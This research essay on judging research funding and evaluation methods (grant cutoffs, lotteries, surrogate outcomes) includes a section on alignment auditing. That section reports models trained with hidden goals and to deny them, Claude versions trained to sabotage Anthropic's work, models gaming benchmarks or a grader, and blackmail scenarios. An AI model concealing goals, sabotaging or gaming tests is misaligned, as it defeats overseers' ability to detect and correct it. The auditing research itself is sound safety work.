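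Metascientists can rarely assign grants at random, so they mostly look for natural experiments, in which a rule or an accident gives a grant to some people and not to others much like them. They might compare recipients with people who had similar records, who narrowly missed the cutoff, or who lost a lottery. Lotteries give the most convincing comparison but are the hardest to find.

### Scientists with permission to fail

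In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) used matching, which compares people with similar records, to ask whether scientists do better work when their funder tolerates failure. In the period they studied, the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), an American charity, appointed scientists for five years at a time, was lenient at the first review, and withdrew its support slowly if it dropped someone. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research funder, usually funded a specific project for three to five years and was much less forgiving at renewal.

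Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the mid-1990s with 393 who had won prestigious early-career prizes but not an HHMI appointment. They used each person's earlier record to estimate p, the probability that HHMI would appoint someone with that record. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the appointees. In one common version of this method, each prizewinner gets a weight of p ÷ (1 − p), so someone with a 50% chance counts as one person and someone with a 20% chance counts as a quarter of a person.

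Finally, they compared how much each group's output changed after the appointments, a method economists call difference-in-differences. If the appointees had always written two more papers a year than the prizewinners, that gap would cancel out.

The appointment led the appointees to publish 39% more papers overall and 96% more in the top 1% by citations. They also published 35% more papers that were cited less than their least cited paper from before the appointment. Azoulay and colleagues took this as a sign that the appointees were taking more risks.

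I think the flops are weaker evidence of risk-taking than they look. If papers rose by 39% and flops by 35%, the share of papers that flopped hardly changed, while the share in the top 1% rose by about 41% (1.96 ÷ 1.39 = 1.41). The appointees may have had more flops simply because they published more. But a risky project that failed so badly that nobody wrote it up wouldn't appear in these figures.

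Matching also can't adjust for anything missing from the records. HHMI's selectors might have noticed that some scientists were about to do their best work, and the estimated effect would then include improvement that HHMI didn't cause. HHMI also gave its scientists money and prestige, so the study can't isolate the effect of tolerating failure. Whether to fund people or projects is still an open question, and in 2025 UKRI, Britain's largest public research funder, announced a grant for a University of Sussex project to study it.

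### Just above and just below the cutoff

A funding cutoff gives a fairer comparison. Reviewers score the applications, and the funder pays for the highest-scoring ones until the money runs out. The last person funded and the first person rejected are probably about equally good, so if their careers then diverge, the grant is a likely cause. Economists call this design regression discontinuity.

Comparing applicants just above and just below the funding line works because reviewers' scores are noisy. Haining Wang's *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (2026) describes an Australian analysis of 620 funded grants, which found that 59% would sometimes have missed out if other reviewers had scored them. Applicants also can't aim for a score just above the line, since they don't control their scores.

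Sometimes a funder makes exceptions near the line, and then you need one more step:

effect of the grant = gap in outcomes at the line ÷ gap in the share funded at the line

Suppose the funder gives grants to 90% of applicants just above the funding line and 20% of those just below it. If 35% of the upper group and 28% of the lower group later get permanent jobs, dividing the 7-point gap in jobs by the 70-point gap in funding gives an estimate that the grant raised the chance of a permanent job by 10 percentage points. This estimate applies only to applicants near the line.

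*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied the main Dutch grants for young scientists, comparing applicants ranked first and second above the funding line with those ranked first and second below it. Over the next eight years, the narrow winners received more than twice as much in later grants as the narrow losers, a difference of about €180,000 that excludes the original €250,000 grant. They were also more likely to be full professors by 2018 (28% compared with 19%). But winning made no visible difference to how many papers they published or how often people cited them.

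Part of the gap arose because fewer narrow losers applied again. Among narrow winners, 59% applied for the next grant up and 26% of the whole group won it. Among narrow losers, 40% applied and 10% of the whole group won. About 44% of the winners who applied succeeded, compared with 25% of the losers who applied. If losers had applied as often as winners and still succeeded 25% of the time, about 15% of them would have won, which would have narrowed the 16-point gap by about 5 points. Bol and colleagues think the first grant itself may have impressed reviewers, though they accept that it may also have given winners time to write better proposals.

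Future reviewers may reward a fellowship's name on an application, which is a reason not to count later grants as evidence that the fellowship produces better researchers.

### Does rejection make scientists better?

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, seemed to find the opposite. They used the same kind of cutoff to study junior scientists who applied to the NIH between 1990 and 2005 for a grant worth about $1.3 million on average. The 561 narrow winners and 623 near-missers within five points of the funding line looked alike on ten measures of their earlier careers.

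Among those who stayed in the NIH system, the near-missers published about as many papers as the near-winners, but more of them were highly cited. Over the first five years, 16.1% of the near-missers' papers were among the top 5% by citations in their field and year, compared with 13.3% for near-winners. The gap was similar in the following five years.

Wang and colleagues tested whether near-missers came out ahead only because the weaker ones gave up after rejection. A near miss did raise the chance of leaving the NIH system for good by about 12.6 percentage points. But they found no difference between the earlier records of the near-missers and near-winners who stayed. They then removed near-winners from the data until both groups had lost the same share of people, choosing those with many papers and few hits to make the remaining near-winners look as good as possible. The near-missers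 were still ahead, so Wang and colleagues concluded that rejection seemed to have made some people better scientists.

The deletion test can make near-missers look better even when rejection improved nobody. Suppose the grant has no effect on anyone's papers. Of 100 near-missers, only the 30 whose work is going best apply again. Of 100 near-winners, 40 apply again for reasons unrelated to their work. Deleting the worst 10 of those 40 leaves 30 in each group. All 30 near-missers are from the top 30 of their group, but only about 12 of the near-winners are, because the other 18 of their top 30 never reapplied.

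A later replication suggests that something like this happened. It pooled almost 110,000 applications to 14 programmes run by six funders in Europe and North America. Near-missers who reapplied had more highly cited papers in the years between their two applications. But the difference disappeared when the researchers counted everyone near the cutoff, including those who never reapplied. The replication also found a much smaller funding advantage than in the Netherlands, with 20% of narrow winners later getting a more senior grant, compared with 18% of narrow losers.

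Even if the original result is right, it doesn't justify rejecting more people. Suppose 80 of 100 near-winners and 68 of 100 near-missers stay, everyone who stays writes 20 papers, and those who leave write none. At the hit rates above, the near-winners would produce about 213 highly cited papers and the near-missers about 219. The total barely changes, but 12 more people lose their careers in the system.

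The Dutch and American studies can both be right. Bol and colleagues tracked the money received by everyone near the funding cutoff, while Wang and colleagues looked at the papers of those who stayed. If rejection discourages people, especially those whose work is going less well, the rejected group will get less money, but the members who remain will look unusually good.

*Science Utopia* (2026) offers a comparison from a simulated research world populated by language models. Narrow winners there got no detectable advantage in later funding, and every narrow loser applied again. This is what you'd expect if discouragement matters a lot, but the estimate was imprecise, and simulated scientists don't depend on funding for a living.

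### What funding lotteries have shown

Chance already decides many cases near the cutoff, and a lottery makes this explicit. In the usual version, which UKRI (2025) calls partial randomisation, the funder pays for the highest-ranked proposals and then draws lots among some of the rest. Some funders draw lots among all proposals judged good enough.

You can learn whether a lottery is a good way to run a grant programme by comparing programmes that use one with programmes that don't. You can also learn what a grant does for the person who gets it by comparing the winners and losers of a single draw. Most funders have reported only on the first question.

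The British Academy has used a lottery since 2022 to award grants of up to £10,000 in the humanities and social sciences. Thomas, Barnett and Emond (*Did the switch to using partial randomisation at The British Academy change*, 2025) compared changes in who applied for these grants with changes in who applied to two of the academy's fellowship schemes. The lottery attracted about 500 extra applicants a year, and the rise was especially large among Asian and British Asian applicants. The academy's chief executive said that rejected applicants accepted the result more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

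Attracting more applicants has both benefits and drawbacks if the number of grants stays the same. In its 2025–26 round, the British Academy made 244 awards from over 1,200 applications. If 500 of those people applied only because of the lottery, they added hundreds of unfunded proposals that people had to write and check.

A German foundation for higher education avoided much of that work by holding the lottery before peer review. Applicants sent an outline of at most 1,500 characters, and the foundation randomly chose 500 applicants to write full proposals for review. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) estimates that this cost 68% less than ordinary review. According to Times Higher Education's *Adding lottery to funding process ‘improves women’s success rates’*, women's chance of success rose by almost a quarter.

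At the Volkswagen Foundation, women submitted one in six successful proposals before 2017 and one in four under a partial lottery. Both German results compare the years before and after a change, so other changes in that period could explain part of the difference. UKRI's *NERC 'Pushing the Frontiers'* (2025) compares a British environmental science programme, which used a partial lottery, with its predecessors, and concludes that the evidence on whether the new programme was more or less biased is hard to interpret.

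The Swiss National Science Foundation uses lotteries more sparingly. Since 2021, it has allowed a draw when the funding line runs through a group of proposals of the same quality, according to *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. These draws make little difference to the programme as a whole, but they produce very clean comparison groups for anyone who follows up the applicants who lost.

The UK Metascience Unit ran its own simulations and trials and concluded in 2025 that there wasn't enough evidence to call partial randomisation highly effective. That seems right. Lotteries can change who applies, and perhaps save time, but none of these results shows that they lead to better research.

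### How wide should the draw be?

James Coe sensibly objects in *Metascience comes of age* that if two proposals differ by 0.2 of a mark, the higher one may really be slightly better. If you ignore that gap, why not ignore a gap of one mark, or ten?

How much a gap between two proposals' scores means depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose reviewers' scores for the same proposal have a standard deviation of 1 mark, and each proposal has three reviewers. The difference between two proposals' average scores has a standard error of √(1/3 + 1/3), or about 0.8 marks. A gap of ten marks would therefore mean a great deal, but a gap of 0.2 is only a quarter of the standard error and means very little.

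More reviewers would reduce the noise. The Metascience Unit found that a measure of reviewers' consistency, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine. This is about what you would expect from averaging. If one reviewer's score has a reliability of r, the average of k reviewers has a reliability of

kr ÷ [1 + (k − 1)r]

An r of about 0.18 gives 0.4 for three reviewers and 0.67 for nine. Few funders can find nine reviewers for every proposal, so some noise near the funding line is unavoidable.

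Drawing lots among all applicants would be a mistake, however. Haining Wang studied 10,625 papers that reviewers had rejected from ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and compared ways to choose which to rescue. Choosing those with the highest average scores led to more citations than a lottery among all of them. Wang also tested a "golden ticket", which lets a single enthusiastic reviewer overrule the others. The papers with the most lopsided support did about as well as papers picked at random. Wang could verify later citations for only 70% of the rejected papers, and citations may miss the kind of originality that golden tickets are meant to protect. Still, the result gives alignment funders a reason to be wary of backing projects that one adviser loves and the others don't.

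*A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) points out that even in a lottery among all proposals above a minimum standard, a clearly weaker proposal can win while a clearly stronger one loses. Limiting the lottery to a narrower range of proposals makes this less likely.

### Small institutes and small teams

Funders also have to choose what kind of organisation to support, and nobody assigns scientists to institutions by lottery. The sociologist J. Rogers Hollingsworth started with nearly 300 major biomedical discoveries of the twentieth century, most of which he identified through prizes, and then studied the institutions where they were made. Those with several discoveries tended to be fairly small and flexible, with frequent contact between scientists from different fields and leaders who knew the science well. His favourite example was the Rockefeller Institute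 in New York.

Hollingsworth also looked at institutions with few or no major discoveries, which makes the study a better guide than copying the winners. But the Rockefeller Institute was rich and could recruit brilliant people, and less talented scientists given the same building and lunch arrangements might not do exceptional work. Success may also have allowed some institutes to stay informal, because institutes with many Nobel laureates face less pressure to add paperwork.

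Wu, Wang and Evans (2019), in a paper called *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, used a much larger sample of over 65 million papers, patents and software projects. They studied the number of people who worked on each one, rather than the size of the institution. They measured how far it displaced earlier work:

D = (a − b) ÷ (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only the references. If all these later papers cite the paper and none of its references, D is 1. If every paper that cites it also cites its references, D is negative.

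Smaller teams had higher scores. Most of this difference remained when Wu and colleagues followed the same people between larger and smaller teams, so differences between the scientists who prefer each team size don't fully explain it. Wu and colleagues saw a role for both sizes, because small teams tend to open up new directions while large teams develop existing ones.

Later researchers found serious problems with the measure. Vincent Holst and colleagues pointed out that a paper whose references are missing from the database gets the maximum score as soon as anyone cites it, because b and c are both 0. Long reference lists can lower the score. Suppose a paper has a = 30, b = 20 and c = 50, so D is 0.1. If its authors had cited more background work, a might be 25, b 25 and c 150, which would make D 0 for the same discovery.

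When Alexander Petersen and colleagues adjusted for this kind of bias, the link between small teams and disruption became very weak, and it reversed for teams of eight or more. I wouldn't split up a productive alignment team because of the 2019 result. Hollingsworth's finding about contact between fields may be more useful, since a large company can arrange such contact without shrinking.

### Which findings carry over to alignment

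The findings about discouragement probably apply best to alignment research, because how people react to rejection is unlikely to depend much on their field. A funder can also see within a year or two whether a rejected applicant has applied again. Bol and colleagues suggest telling unsuccessful applicants how close they came, which would take an alignment funder very little time.

The HHMI result is harder to apply to alignment, because the benefits appeared over many years and the study measured them in citations, which in alignment mostly reflect what other researchers are interested in. An alignment researcher with a difficult theoretical problem may well need freedom to fail as much as a biologist does. A five-year appointment is a strange choice if you expect AI to become extremely powerful within three years, but you could still give someone 18 months without demanding a paper halfway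 through.

The study would also be difficult to repeat in alignment research. Azoulay and colleagues used 466 scientists, more than three quarters of McAleese's 2025 estimate of the number of people doing technical AI safety work. Many alignment researchers have published for only a few years, so they have little record to match them on.

All these methods also depend on one person's grant not affecting the comparison group. That's nearly true among thousands of NIH applicants, but alignment is a small field, where a rejected applicant may join a winner's project three months later or lose a job to the winner.

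The evidence on team size applies least to alignment research. A team of two might have a better idea than a team of 20, but it will still need a company's help if testing the idea means retraining a frontier model.

### A coin toss for the last place

An alignment fellowship could run a useful lottery now to test what the fellowship does for people, because the trial can use everyone in the draw, including those who aren't selected. *Where next for partial randomisation of research funding* (Stafford, Rombach and colleagues, 2023) explains why it would be impractical to test whether lotteries select better projects. Such a trial has to compare funded projects, and a call with 100 applications may fund only 10.

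Suppose a programme has 40 mentors and 120 places. Each mentor fills two places as usual. For the third, the mentor names two applicants they would be equally happy to take, and the organisers toss a coin to choose between them. This should reduce the worry that mentors won't volunteer if they can't choose their own fellows. A mentor who names a favourite and a much weaker applicant will get the weaker one half the time, so mentors have a good reason to name two applicants of similar strength.

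Each round gives 40 winners and 40 losers. If half of the losers go on to work in AI safety, the usual sample-size formula gives the smallest increase that the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting:

| Rounds | People in each group | Smallest detectable rise from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 29 percentage points |
| 2 | 80 | 21 percentage points |
| 5 | 200 | 14 percentage points |

Several fellowships could pool their results to get an answer sooner. Before the first lottery, they should publish the main outcome and how they will measure it. I'd choose the number of months each person spends on AI safety work over the next two years, because it also captures the benefit of starting sooner. If that number has a standard deviation of nine months, they could detect a difference of about four months with two rounds.

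The organisers should follow everyone, and count anyone who leaves the field as working zero months from then on. Studying only those who stayed would repeat the problem in the NIH study. Public web pages will show where most people work, and a small payment should persuade many of the others to answer a short survey. To measure quality too, the organisers could ask each person for their best piece of work, remove the names, and have experienced researchers score it without knowing who won the toss. Anyone with nothing to submit would get the lowest score.

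Some lottery losers will get into another fellowship, as rejected MATS applicants may, and the main comparison should still include them. To estimate the effect of fellowships in general, the organisers can use the same division as for a leaky cutoff. If 95% of winners and 35% of losers do some fellowship, the organisers would divide the difference in outcomes by 0.6, the gap between those two shares.

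Stafford and colleagues mention the risk of stigma for people who win by lottery, so the programme shouldn't reveal which fellows got in that way. It should tell all applicants about the lottery before they apply. The losers also deserve to know that they came close, but telling them may encourage them to keep going. The trial would then compare a fellowship with an encouraging rejection, which could underestimate how much the programme helps compared with an ordinary rejection.

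That effect is worth testing separately. The programme could take 400 rejected applicants who scored just below the mentors' choices and tell a random half how close they were. If 25% of those who get the standard letter apply again, a trial of this size could detect a rise to about 38%. The trial needs no extra places and no mentors' time, and the organisers would know the result by the next application deadline.

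## Short-term measures in place of the final outcome

Finding out who applied again is useful because applying again may lead to good research years later. Statisticians call an early measure that stands in for a late one a surrogate outcome. Cancer researchers, for example, often check whether a drug shrinks tumours, because learning whether patients live longer would take years.

### How to predict a late outcome

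Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, explain how to combine several early measures into one estimate of a late effect. The method needs two sets of data. The first is usually an experiment, in which researchers know who got a treatment and how everyone did on some early measures, S, but don't yet know the final outcome, Y. The second comes from the past and includes both S and Y, though it needn't include the treatment. Researchers use the past data to learn how to predict Y from S. They then predict Y for everyone in the experiment and compare the two groups:

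estimated effect = average predicted Y with the treatment − average predicted Y without it

Athey and colleagues tested this on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. They set aside the later results for one site, Riverside, and predicted them using records from three other sites. Eighteen months of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments gave an estimate close to the real long-term effect. For employment, the estimate had a standard error 35% smaller than one based on the full nine years, because it left out much of the luck in people's later careers.

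Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, tested the surrogate index on 200 experiments at Netflix. With 14 days of data, they reached the same statistical conclusion as with 63 days about 95% of the time. But the early data identified only 65–79% of the changes that Netflix would have launched based on the 63-day results. Overall agreement can be high despite these misses if most changes make no clear difference.

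### A higher score without more safety

The method's main condition is that the treatment affects the final outcome, Y, only through the early results, S. If you know someone's early results, also knowing whether they had the treatment should not help you predict their final outcome.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that records of past AI models show 2 fewer serious incidents per million tasks for each extra point on an honesty benchmark. A team tries a new training method on some models, chosen at random, and it raises their average score from 70 to 80. The surrogate index estimate is 10 × 2 = 20 fewer incidents per million tasks. But 7 of the 10 points came from the models learning to recognise the benchmark's questions, which doesn't change their behaviour elsewhere. Only the other 3 came from the models becoming more honest, so the real effect is 3 × 2 = 6 fewer incidents per million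 tasks.

A model that scores 80 because of the new method will cause as many incidents as an ordinary model that scores 73. The condition therefore fails, because knowing how the team trained a model still helps predict its incidents once you know its score.

The method could do harm while the score rises, for example if it taught models to misbehave when they detect no sign of a test. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes a commercial version, in which people use a product more in the short term but fewer of them stay. It also warns that a hidden factor may influence both S and Y. If careful companies get higher scores and also monitor their models better, raising the score will prevent fewer incidents than past records suggest.

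Using several early measures helps. Athey and colleagues give the example of a clickbait advertisement that gets many clicks but no extra sales. Someone who also measured how long people stayed on the website would be less likely to overrate the advertisement. An alignment team could add a measure that a model's ability to recognise tests is unlikely to affect, such as misbehaviour in records of ordinary use.

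The harder problem for alignment is that nobody has past data on AI systems more capable than their overseers, with both early test scores and a reliable verdict on how safe each system turned out to be. Without such data, nobody can replace the invented 2 in the example with a measured number or check whether the main condition holds. Even if the data existed, they would help only if the earlier models were similar enough to the new ones for the same relationship between S and Y to apply.

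The simplest shortcut is to use the short-run effect on a metric, perhaps multiplied by a conversion factor, as the estimate of the long-run effect on that same metric. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), which describes practice in industry, calls this an "autosurrogate". Treating a rise in a safety score as an equal rise in safety is similar, but the conversion factor is unknown.

Athey and colleagues want researchers to build a library of early measures that have successfully predicted late outcomes. Alignment researchers could start one for outcomes that do occur, such as incidents involving released models. Anthropic blamed two faults for the 2026 security-test incidents and had already described both in reports on earlier models, so those reports would make a good first entry. The library would show which tests predict next year's incidents, though these are still far from the final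 outcome.

### Finding a flaw that somebody planted

Researchers can also create a test case whose answer is known. In an auditing game, one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and other teams try to find it without knowing what it is. Sam Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model had a secret goal of doing whatever the reward models used in RLHF would rate highly, and had learned not to admit this. Three of the four teams found the goal, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). That is encouraging, but with only four teams the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from 19% to 99%.

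People who have learned the model's goal can't be tested on it again, and expert auditors are scarce, so researchers gave the same model to AI agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, partly because agents tended to fixate on their first ideas. Running many agents and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. The researchers had used this model while developing the agent, so it might do worse on an unfamiliar one.

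Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models for agents to audit. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They put each behaviour into four models, one for each combination of two ways of teaching it and two ways of training the model not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and a run counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

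The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many different snippets of text, which the tested model continued outside the usual chat format.

These averages combine very different results from different kinds of test model. Across all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest kind, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on the hardest kind, which had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. On these hardest models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) also reports that interpretability results depend strongly on how researchers trained the test model. Nobody knows which kind of training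 best imitates a flaw that arises by accident in a future model.

Running the full agent is slow, so the researchers also used a quicker surrogate test to improve their tools. It measured whether a tool's output contained useful information about the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but didn't help the agent. In one case, summaries of a model's conversations plainly described the model becoming more and more enthusiastic, but agents mistook this for flattery.

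An average score can also hide important evidence. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two harmless versions. A researcher working with an auditing agent classified all five correctly within two hours; the chance of doing so by guessing is about 3%. Working alone, the agent caught one of the three saboteurs. It had usually flagged sabotage in individual conversations, but averaging scores over thousands of them hid the evidence. These saboteurs hadn't learned to hide their sabotage, so better-disguised ones would probably be harder to catch.

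### Should auditors try to raise a score?

Marks wants to build a field around such games. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, he proposes that auditing researchers should build tools that raise an AI agent's success rate on a standard set of test models. This would make auditing the kind of work that Carlsmith finds easiest to judge. (Researchers who study how weak supervisors can train stronger models already have such a score, called performance gap recovered.)

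Marks complains that a project normally gets one bit of feedback, which is how well people receive the paper. The answer to a yes-or-no question provides a full bit only when both answers are equally likely, so if one paper in five gets a good reception, the reception provides about 0.72 bits. Richard Ngo replies that researchers get a huge amount of feedback from reality while they work, and that great researchers can judge the quality of their own research.

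Marks and Ngo are counting different things. Fifty experiments might give a researcher 50 bits about how models behave without showing whether a new tool would help anyone find a flaw. AuditBench is much better evidence on that question than a paper's reception. Each tool gets 56 × 16 = 896 attempts. If the attempts were independent, the difference between two tools would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points. The best tool beat ordinary chat by 22.5 points. The attempts aren't independent, because they involve only 14 behaviours, but a lead that large is unlikely to be luck.

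Ngo's stronger objection is that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. He wants junior researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else does, rather than improve a score someone else designed. He also argues that the greatest scientific advances change what people think is worth measuring. Before Darwin, biologists could hardly have listed the problems his theory would solve. Ngo thinks it is healthy that newcomers don't know what to work on, because the field really is confusing.

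Marks agrees that bad metrics are worse than none. He says he is defending a specific metric he chose after a lot of thought, and he asks Ngo to explain what is wrong with it. He also thinks that people with a real insight should be able to solve a problem nobody else can, as atomic physicists did when they built a far more powerful bomb in 1945.

Others in the discussion gave more specific reasons for doubt. One pointed out that current models are bad at keeping secrets, so simple questioning works better on them than it would on the models that worry him most. Another expected most methods to succeed almost always or almost never on a given test model. If so, finding a model that defeats every existing method is more useful than raising a success rate from 50% to 60%. Good test models also take a lot of work to build. The one in the 2025 game took an estimated 8–12 months of full-time work.

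### Flaws that nobody planted

Marks had warned in the same post that it would be "pretty scary" if all the evidence for auditing methods came from planted flaws. A year later he helped test some of those methods on naturally occurring ones. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) collected odd model responses to a large and varied set of prompts, mostly from real users. An AI agent then edited each prompt in several ways to find out what caused the behaviour.

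For example, in 26 of 30 attempts, Google's Gemma model gave 2 to 9 as the range of random numbers a piece of code would produce, when the real range was 2 to 11. The code called its two inputs "max" and "min", although "max" wasn't the maximum. When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts.

The researchers then asked other AI agents to predict whether particular edits would change a model's behaviour. Some agents saw only the conversation, while others could also use one of three interpretability tools, including SAEs, that had helped in earlier auditing games. None of the tools improved the predictions. The result was the same for agents from three companies, and it did not change after Claude Fable 5 spent a night looking for better ways to use the tools.

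Karvonen and colleagues warn against concluding that the tools are useless. Most of the behaviours were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories, whereas Anthropic often uses the tools to investigate more sophisticated behaviour, such as a model writing code to fool a grader. The tools might also reveal something that the conversation doesn't, such as a model recognising that it is in a test. But the tools failed to help when people could check the causes of the behaviour, which is a bad sign for using them when people can't.

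This supports Ngo's warning, because a team that chose its tools by their success in earlier games would have expected them to help here. It also supports Marks, because discovering the problem took another quantitative test of a kind he had asked for. Neither result is much evidence for or against Ngo's larger claim that the most important ideas will change what people measure. Auditing scores compare how many planted flaws different tools find, so they can't show whether a theorist who uses no tools is doing useful work.

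More realistic test models should help, but judging their realism requires more proxies. *How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes several measures of realism and finds that they correlate with how easily auditors can find what is wrong with a model. It also warns that people could train test models to do well on those measures without making them realistic. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people try to score well on it. A field that adopts Marks's proposal should therefore keep some test models secret from the people who build the tools, and replace them as AI changes.

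### Safety scores that follow general ability

A safety score can also rise simply because models have become more capable. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happened in *Safetywashing*. They used a standard statistical method to find the single score that best captured the differences between dozens of models on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. This general ability score explained about 70% of the variation. They then checked whether models with higher scores also ranked higher on safety benchmarks.

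Scores on safety benchmarks often rose with general ability. General ability had a rank correlation of 0.79 with MT-Bench, which measures how well a chatbot's answers match human preferences, and 0.62 with Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. People often treated both as measures of alignment. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present the higher scores as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues called safetywashing. They recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with general ability.

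A benchmark that correlates highly with general capability is a poor way to judge a safety research practice, though it may still measure safety, since more capable models may really cause fewer accidents. Suppose a company's safety score rises from 60 to 72, and other companies' models of the same general capability average 70. Only 2 of the 12 points then need an explanation other than general capability. This comparison could underestimate the safety team's contribution, because the other companies have safety teams too.

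The more recent *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. It found a different problem, which is that benchmarks supposedly measuring the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. It also found the old problem in BBQ, a test of social bias, whose rankings were more like those on reasoning tests than those on other bias tests. Yet BBQ is often the only bias test that companies report when they release a model.

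*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found similar disagreement among tests of AI agents. Among the first seven models compared, those that did well on one safety test tended to do badly on another, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02, so the apparent trade-off between two kinds of safety probably doesn't exist.

One of these benchmarks, R-Judge, asks a model to read records of what AI agents did and decide which were unsafe. Its main score, F1, combines precision, the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right, with recall, the share of unsafe records that it catches:

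F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

In the version that Wang and colleagues used, 52.7% of the records were unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 1.054 ÷ 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower, even though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. Before using a score to judge research, it's worth checking what a program that ignores its input would get.

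Models with better general ability sometimes behaved worse. In fictional scenarios that tempted models to blackmail someone or leak information, the correlation between general knowledge and safe behaviour was −0.44, which is only just distinguishable from zero with 21 models. Still, Ren and colleagues' warning now applies to some safety benchmarks and not others, so a funder has to check each one separately.

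### Designing your own feedback

Individual researchers, like funders, may wait years to find out whether they are thinking well. Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, proposes that people start by inventing better feedback loops. His first exercise uses puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics*. You take as long as you like on each puzzle, aim to get 95% right, and ask yourself afterwards whether you found a better way of thinking. Arnold considers these puzzles inadequate, and said he would probably give up if he hadn't found much better exercises within six months.

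Another forum user described three ways to improve feedback: making it faster, less noisy or richer. A forecaster who writes down only a probability learns very little when the answer arrives. If they also write down their reasons, they can find out which were wrong.

One critic objected that feedback loops work well in engineering, where you know what you are trying to build, but can hurt a young science. When Darwin set out on the *Beagle*, he believed that species were permanent, so he couldn't have practised getting closer to the theory of evolution. The critic thought early scientific work often means staying confused for years. That is hard to explain to a funder, and someone who needs to show progress will be tempted to replace a vague but important question with a precise but less important one.

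Arnold replied that his proposal was about training people, and that nobody should choose research questions by how quickly they can get feedback. He thought researchers were already drifting towards easy machine-learning projects because the feedback was quick, much as Wentworth says Bob did. He hoped better exercises would give people an alternative to joining them or choosing a direction and hoping for the best.

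That is a good answer if the exercises work, but a puzzle score is also a surrogate. One person practised the method on a puzzle game for about ten hours and then beat six bonus levels that had seemed impossible, which shows that they got better at the game. Another critic suspected that such practice mostly transfers to other problems whose answers somebody already knows, but admitted that the physicist Michael Faraday was a counterexample, because he had excellent feedback and was also very good at finding new questions.

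Darwin also got some quick feedback by trying to predict what rock formations would look like before he reached them, which may have trained him to notice small differences that other people missed. He could make these predictions without knowing what theory he would end up with. An alignment researcher with no metric to improve can do much the same by writing down what they expect from each experiment before running it.

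## Controlled experiments on how research is done

Writing down what you expect also protects you from misjudging whether a way of working helped. In early 2025, 16 experienced software developers predicted how much time AI tools would save them, used the tools on some tasks and not on others, and then estimated how much time they had saved. Both before and after, they thought the tools made them faster, but the tools slowed them down.

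### Developers who misjudged their own speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes this trial, which was run at METR. The developers worked on large open-source projects they knew well, and METR paid them $150 an hour. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing a bug, and the tasks took about two hours on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI for that task. If they could, they chose their own tools, mostly the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

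The trial measured

change in time = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The developers forecast that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24%, and after the study they estimated that it had cut it by 20%. The measured effect was a 19% increase, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Outside experts' forecasts were even less accurate, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning researchers a 38% cut.

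If a task took 60 minutes without AI, the developers thought it took 48 minutes with AI, but it actually took about 71. The measured times also came from the developers, who reported how long they had spent on each task, so their overall impression conflicted with their own records. A researcher who wonders whether a habit saves time could run a small version of this trial alone by listing some tasks, tossing a coin for each to decide whether to use the habit, and recording how long each one takes.

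This result is a reason for caution about the surveys that training programmes send to their alumni. MATS asked people whether a publication would have happened without the programme, which is harder to judge than what the developers were asked. Each developer had just finished about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, and their estimates were still off by 39 percentage points. Alumni have no such comparison to draw on. Their errors may be smaller or in the other direction, but a funder shouldn't treat their guesses as measurements.

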